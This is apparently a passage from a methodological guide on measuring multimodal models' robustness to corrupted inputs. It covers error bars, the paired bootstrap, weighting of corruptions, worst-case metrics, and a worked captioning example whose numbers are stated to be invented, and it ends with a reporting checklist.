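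*Same Content, Different Answers* suggests that inconsistent reasoning arises when text and images occupy separate regions of the embedding space. The matching test checks only whether the right label is closer to a picture than the wrong ones are, so it doesn't measure this separation directly. A model can pass even if all the labels are far from all the pictures, and CLIP matches pictures and captions well despite such a gap. The correlation also covers only the 11 open models, because the test needs access to a model's internal states. Better-trained models probably do better at both matching and reasoning, which would produce the same correlation even if neither caused the other.

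Training data is another possible cause. *XModBench* compares Qwen2.5-Omni with EchoInk-R1, which another group made by training Qwen2.5-Omni further. EchoInk-R1's average accuracy is slightly higher, at 59.2% against 58.6%, but its disparity between text and audio grew from −37 to −43, and its disparity between text and vision grew from −19 to −25. The disparity between vision and audio shrank by a point. *XModBench* attributes the larger disparities to further training on data that didn't mix the modalities. This comparison is better than most because the two models share a starting point, but it covers only one pair, and the extra training differed in more than one way.

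An internal signal that predicts disagreement may not cause it. Low confidence, for example, may predict that the text and image versions will get different answers only because hard questions produce both. A causal test has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. The tester could take a question that the model solves as text but not as an image, copy part of its internal state from the text run into the image run, and check whether the answer becomes correct. As a control, the tester could copy the same part from an unrelated question. If that changes the answer just as often, the intervention is only disturbing the model.

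## Judging a result: error bars, averages and what to report

Someone choosing between two models usually starts from a table in which one of them has a slightly higher score. In MMCBench's text-to-image ranking, the generators in places 14 to 17 have almost the same total:

| Captions, corruption | Anything Midjourney v4.1 | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Stable Diffusion v1 | Kandinsky 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
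| Hard, heavy | 491 | 491 | 493 | 488 |
| Hard, light | 595 | 590 | 591 | 588 |
| Random, heavy | 510 | 513 | 511 | 510 |
| Random, light | 623 | 623 | 620 | 627 |
| Total | 554.75 | 554.25 | 553.75 | 553.25 |

The highest and lowest totals differ by 1.5 points out of 2,300, or 0.00065 in the mean cosine. Kandinsky 2.2 has the lowest total but the highest score of the four on random captions under light corruption. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so readers must judge for themselves whether a gap of this size is meaningful.

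### How many observations are there?

A set of 1,000 captions under 23 corruptions produces 23,000 pictures, but these are not independent observations. A generator that can't draw corrugated walls will probably do badly on most of the 23 versions of a caption that mentions one.

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of items. For independent observations, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. If each item has *m* corrupted versions whose scores have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than this formula implies by a factor of

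$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 23 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 12. The 23,000 pictures then contain about as much information as 1,900 independent ones, and the naive standard error is about 3.5 times too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real tests of language models. One of them, MGSM, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, which is much like having ten corrupted versions of each problem. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping them by problem gave 1.62.

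The simplest solution is to average each item's scores over all the corruptions first, which leaves one number per item. If the items come in groups, such as several recordings by the same speaker, the speaker is the unit to count.

For the four generators, suppose that the difference between two models' averages on the same caption has a standard deviation of 0.03. This is an assumption, because MMCBench's tables don't include scores for individual captions. The totals combine two sets of 1,000 captions, so the standard error is 0.03/√2000, or about 0.00067. The gap of 0.00065 is only about one standard error, so the order of the four generators isn't meaningful. Under the same assumption, any gap of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. Nine of the 26 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are smaller than that.

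### Comparing two models on the same items

Testers should compare two models item by item when both were tested on the same items. Some photographs are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each photograph removes much of this shared difficulty. Suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.06 across 1,000 photographs, with a correlation of 0.8 between the models, and model A loses 0.004 less than model B on average. If the tester pairs the results, the 95% interval for this difference is 0.004 ± 0.0024, which excludes zero. Without pairing, the interval is 0.004 ± 0.0053, which includes zero.

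The paired bootstrap calculates such an interval without assuming a particular distribution:

1. For each model and item, average the scores over the corruptions and subtract the result from the clean score. This gives one loss per item.
2. Subtract A's loss from B's on each item.
3. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Use the same draw for both models.
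4. Average the differences for the drawn items.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times and sort the averages.
6. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Resampling for error bars must keep all versions of an item together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses a similar procedure with 1,000 draws and also averages over several random seeds. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is designed for comparisons paired by question and grouped by repeated runs.

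For a plain average, the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives almost the same interval as the bootstrap, which Miller considers unnecessary in that case. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula for the standard error, such as the share of the clean score that a model keeps, or its rank. Ranks need particular caution because MMCBench's 27 generators form 351 pairs, and even if all the generators were equally good, about 18 pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level.

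Rerunning the whole test cannot replace resampling the items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs on the same items measure only prediction noise. A model with fixed seeds may give identical results on every run, but a different set of 1,000 captions could still reverse the ranking.

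Repeated runs help narrow the interval. In the tests Wang studied, prediction noise (the variation between a model's answers to the same question) was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question made comparisons much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models typically had to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points. These tests had right and wrong answers, and similarity scores may behave differently.

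A few seeds are not enough if the analysis uses only each seed's overall result. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) tested small improvements with three seeds each. Single runs showed gains of 0.46 to 2.29 percentage points, but none reached significance. This is weak evidence that the gains were false, because a permutation test on three paired differences cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, however large the gain. The test works by switching the signs of the differences, and three differences allow only eight combinations of signs.

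If the interval for the difference between A and B includes zero, the test hasn't shown which is better. They may still differ, since a small test produces a wide interval. To claim equivalence, the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. The same margin helps the tester avoid treating a trivial difference as important. With about 17,000 captions, a test would probably detect a real difference of 0.00065 between two generators, but no user would notice it.

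### The list of corruptions can decide the ranking

When every type of corruption has equal weight, the average depends on which types the compiler chose to list, so it isn't neutral. The invented scores below illustrate this with MMCBench's list of text corruptions.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character corruptions (11 types) | 0.82 | 0.76 | A |
| Word corruptions (8 types) | 0.70 | 0.73 | B |
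| Sentence corruptions (4 types) | 0.66 | 0.72 | B |
| Average, equal weight for each of the 23 types | 0.750 | 0.743 | A |
| Average, equal weight for each family | 0.727 | 0.737 | B |
| Typed messages (80% character, 15% word, 5% sentence) | 0.794 | 0.754 | A |
| Dictated messages (10%, 60%, 30%) | 0.700 | 0.730 | B |

Averages with different weights measure different things, so a narrow error bar can't show which one to use. The best weights are based on the errors found in the intended product's inputs. If no such data exist, the tester can report each family of corruptions separately and weight the families equally in the average. In either case, the tester should choose the weights before seeing the results.

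Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, found a similar imbalance in ImageNet-C. Eight of its 15 corruptions (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) overlap heavily, so training a classifier on one of them tends to help with the others. The classifier DeepAugment had a corruption error 22 points lower than a standard ResNet-50's on these eight, but only 10 points lower on the other seven. A tester with results for many models can look for overlap by checking which corruptions rank the models nearly the same way.

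### Radar charts and worst cases

Zhang and colleagues show results for individual corruptions as radar charts, in which each spoke is one corruption and each line is one of five selected models. On every spoke, they divide the scores by the best model's score, so the best model always gets 1. This hides how much the models lose. In the following invented example, random deletion halves both models' scores, but the chart looks the same as for random capitals:

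| Input | A's score | B's score | A on the chart | B on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.300 | 0.290 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Random capitals | 0.290 | 0.280 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Random deletion | 0.150 | 0.145 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Adding a better model to the chart would also shrink the shapes of all the others, even though their scores had not changed. A plain table of scores with the clean baseline and intervals avoids both problems.

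An average hides rare disasters. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore also reports each model's largest loss and its severe-failure rate, the share of the 133 settings in which it loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Two of its models show why both figures are useful:

| Model (MMBench) | Average loss | Largest loss | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | About 2.1 points | 33.9 points | 4.5% (6 settings) |
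| InternVL3.5-14B | About 2.7 points | 29.4 points | 9.0% (12 settings) |

Molmo2 has the smaller average loss and half as many severe failures, but it loses more than the other model under the strongest upsampling, which is the worst case for both. Someone whose software never enlarges images can ignore that case and would probably prefer Molmo2, at least if the two models are equally accurate on clean images.

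These figures have errors too. The largest of 133 losses is large partly by chance, so the tester should measure it again on new items. A severe-failure rate can change a lot if many losses are close to the threshold. On MMMU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B has a severe-failure rate of 27.1%, but the threshold is only 3.3 points and the model's average loss is about 2.6 points. Its published flip rates imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for a typical setting, so a different sample of questions could move many settings across the threshold.

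Each item can also be scored by its worst case. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, asked language models each medical question in 26 versions with altered answer options. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by at least 10 points when only questions answered correctly in every version counted. For MedLlama3, whose ordinary accuracy was close to GPT-4o's, the reported scores imply a drop of more than 50 points. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each version would pass only 77% of the questions. The worst-case score should appear beside the average, with the number of versions.

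### Settings that change the result

**Sampling.** Zhang and colleagues describe their greedy-decoding scores as a lower bound on what the models can do. This is doubtful for the output-only score, because greedy decoding removes random variation, which usually makes two captions more alike. A product that samples its answers may therefore be less consistent than the same model was in the benchmark. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Keeping the product's own setting and averaging several answers is better.

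**Prompt wording.** When *VLM-RobustBench* prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to answer MMMU-Pro questions with a single letter, the model scored 35.2% on clean images and lost about half a point on average under corruption. When prompted to think step by step, it scored 42.0% and lost 3.1 points. The step-by-step prompt makes the model look much more fragile, even though the model also answers more accurately on corrupted images with that prompt.

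The report should give the image size after the model's own resizing and explain how the scoring treated refusals. Dropping refusals from the average rewards a model for declining the hardest images.

A company can update a model behind an interface without changing its name. If a tester runs model A in March and model B in May, or the clean images a month before the corrupted ones, they may mistake an update for a difference between the models or an effect of the corruption. The tester should record the exact version and dates, mix the conditions in random order, and repeat some clean items at the end. They can also compare two runs of the same model, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls a null test. If the analysis regularly finds a difference between such runs, something is wrong with the procedure.

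### A small test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to use a captioning model to describe phone photographs to people who can't see them. A tester has to find out how much ordinary damage to the photographs affects the model. The numbers in this example are invented.

The tester draws 200 photographs at random from those that volunteers sent in, and chooses JPEG compression, noise and motion blur, each at a mild and a strong setting. Five people look at a sample of the strongly damaged photographs and confirm that they can still tell what they show. The tester decides in advance that a loss of less than 5% of the range between unrelated and clean captions is too small to matter.

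The model captions every clean photograph twice and every damaged version once, using the product's usual settings and a limit of 40 words, for a total of 1,600 captions. For the input-output score, CLIP compares each caption with the clean photograph. For the output-only score, a sentence encoder compares each caption with the first clean caption. Shuffling the clean captions among the photographs gives the score for unrelated pairs.

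| Condition | Input-output | Share lost | Output-only | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.300 | | 0.880 (second run against first) | |
| JPEG, mild | 0.300 | 0% | 0.878 | 0% |
| JPEG, strong | 0.298 | 1% | 0.865 | 3% |
| Noise, mild | 0.297 | 2% | 0.862 | 3% |
| Noise, strong | 0.284 | 8% | 0.802 | 15% |
| Blur, mild | 0.290 | 5% | 0.835 | 8% |
| Blur, strong | 0.252 | 24% | 0.700 | 34% |
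| Unrelated pairs | 0.100 | | 0.350 | |

Agreement between the two clean runs is 0.880, and the tester measures output-only losses from that noise floor. The input-output loss averages 0.0132 over the six conditions, or 6.6% of the range. The 200 average losses, one per photograph, have a standard deviation of 0.030, so the standard error is 0.0021 and the 95% interval runs from 4.5% to 8.7% of the range. Treating the 1,200 damaged captions as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.045, would have given a standard error of 0.0013, which is much too small.

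The average is not very informative here, because strong blur causes about three-fifths of the total loss. The interval for the loss is 20% to 28% under strong blur and −0.7% to 2.7% under strong JPEG compression. The tester can call the JPEG loss negligible because its whole interval lies within the 5% margin. The fact that the interval includes zero would not be enough to justify this.

The model declined to describe 12 of the 200 strongly blurred photographs. Each refusal scored about 0.10, like an unrelated caption, so refusals accounted for about a quarter of the loss from strong blur. A person then read the captions for 50 of the photographs and found false statements in three captions of the clean versions and 14 captions of the strongly blurred versions. Twelve captions became false with blur and one became true, a net increase of 22 percentage points (interval roughly 9 to 35), so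 the score was evidently detecting real mistakes.

The test supports this claim: "On photographs like these, strong motion blur reduces the measured match between this model version's captions and the pictures by about 24% (95% interval 20% to 28%), and makes false statements more common. Strong JPEG compression has a negligible effect on the match." It doesn't support calling the model "93% reliable". To compare the model with another captioner, the tester would run the second model on the same files and bootstrap the differences between the two models' losses.

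### A checklist for the report

- **Models:** exact versions, test dates, and the settings for sampling, prompt, output length and image size.
- **Items:** their source and number, how the tester selected them, which models helped, and whether the tested models may have trained on them.
- **Corruptions:** every type with its actual settings, software version and random seeds, and the results of the check with human readers.
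- **Scoring:** the scoring model, how well it agrees with people on clean and corrupted material, and how it treats refusals.
- **Baselines:** the clean score, the score for unrelated pairs, and the noise floor from repeated clean runs.
- **Results:** both consistency scores where possible, with a table for each corruption and severity, the largest loss, the severe-failure rate and the number of refusals.
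- **Weights:** how the average combines the corruptions, and whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of independent items, the unit of resampling, and paired intervals for any comparison between models.
- **Data:** the score for every item, so that others can calculate differences the report left out.

### Claims that a consistency score can't support

A model that does well on one set of corruptions may not cope with others. Laugros and colleagues tested four classifiers that did better than a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. On two corruptions the benchmark didn't cover, a border around the image and a blanked-out square, three of the four did worse than the standard model.

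Laugros, Caplier and Ospici found in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) that some sets of simulated corruptions predict robustness to natural changes better than others. With six corruptions from two families, the average correlation with robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, was 0.70. With one corruption from each of six families, it was 0.76. These figures come from image classifiers and may not carry over to multimodal models, but a varied list of corruptions is a sensible choice for them too.

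A similarity score can't show that a model is safe to use, because safety depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone notices it, and the score measures neither. To judge safety, a hospital would have to count dangerous errors, such as wrong doses, and test how its staff respond to them.

The table doesn't show that the model can resist attackers. Even the largest loss is the largest only among the settings the tester chose, and an attacker can use others.
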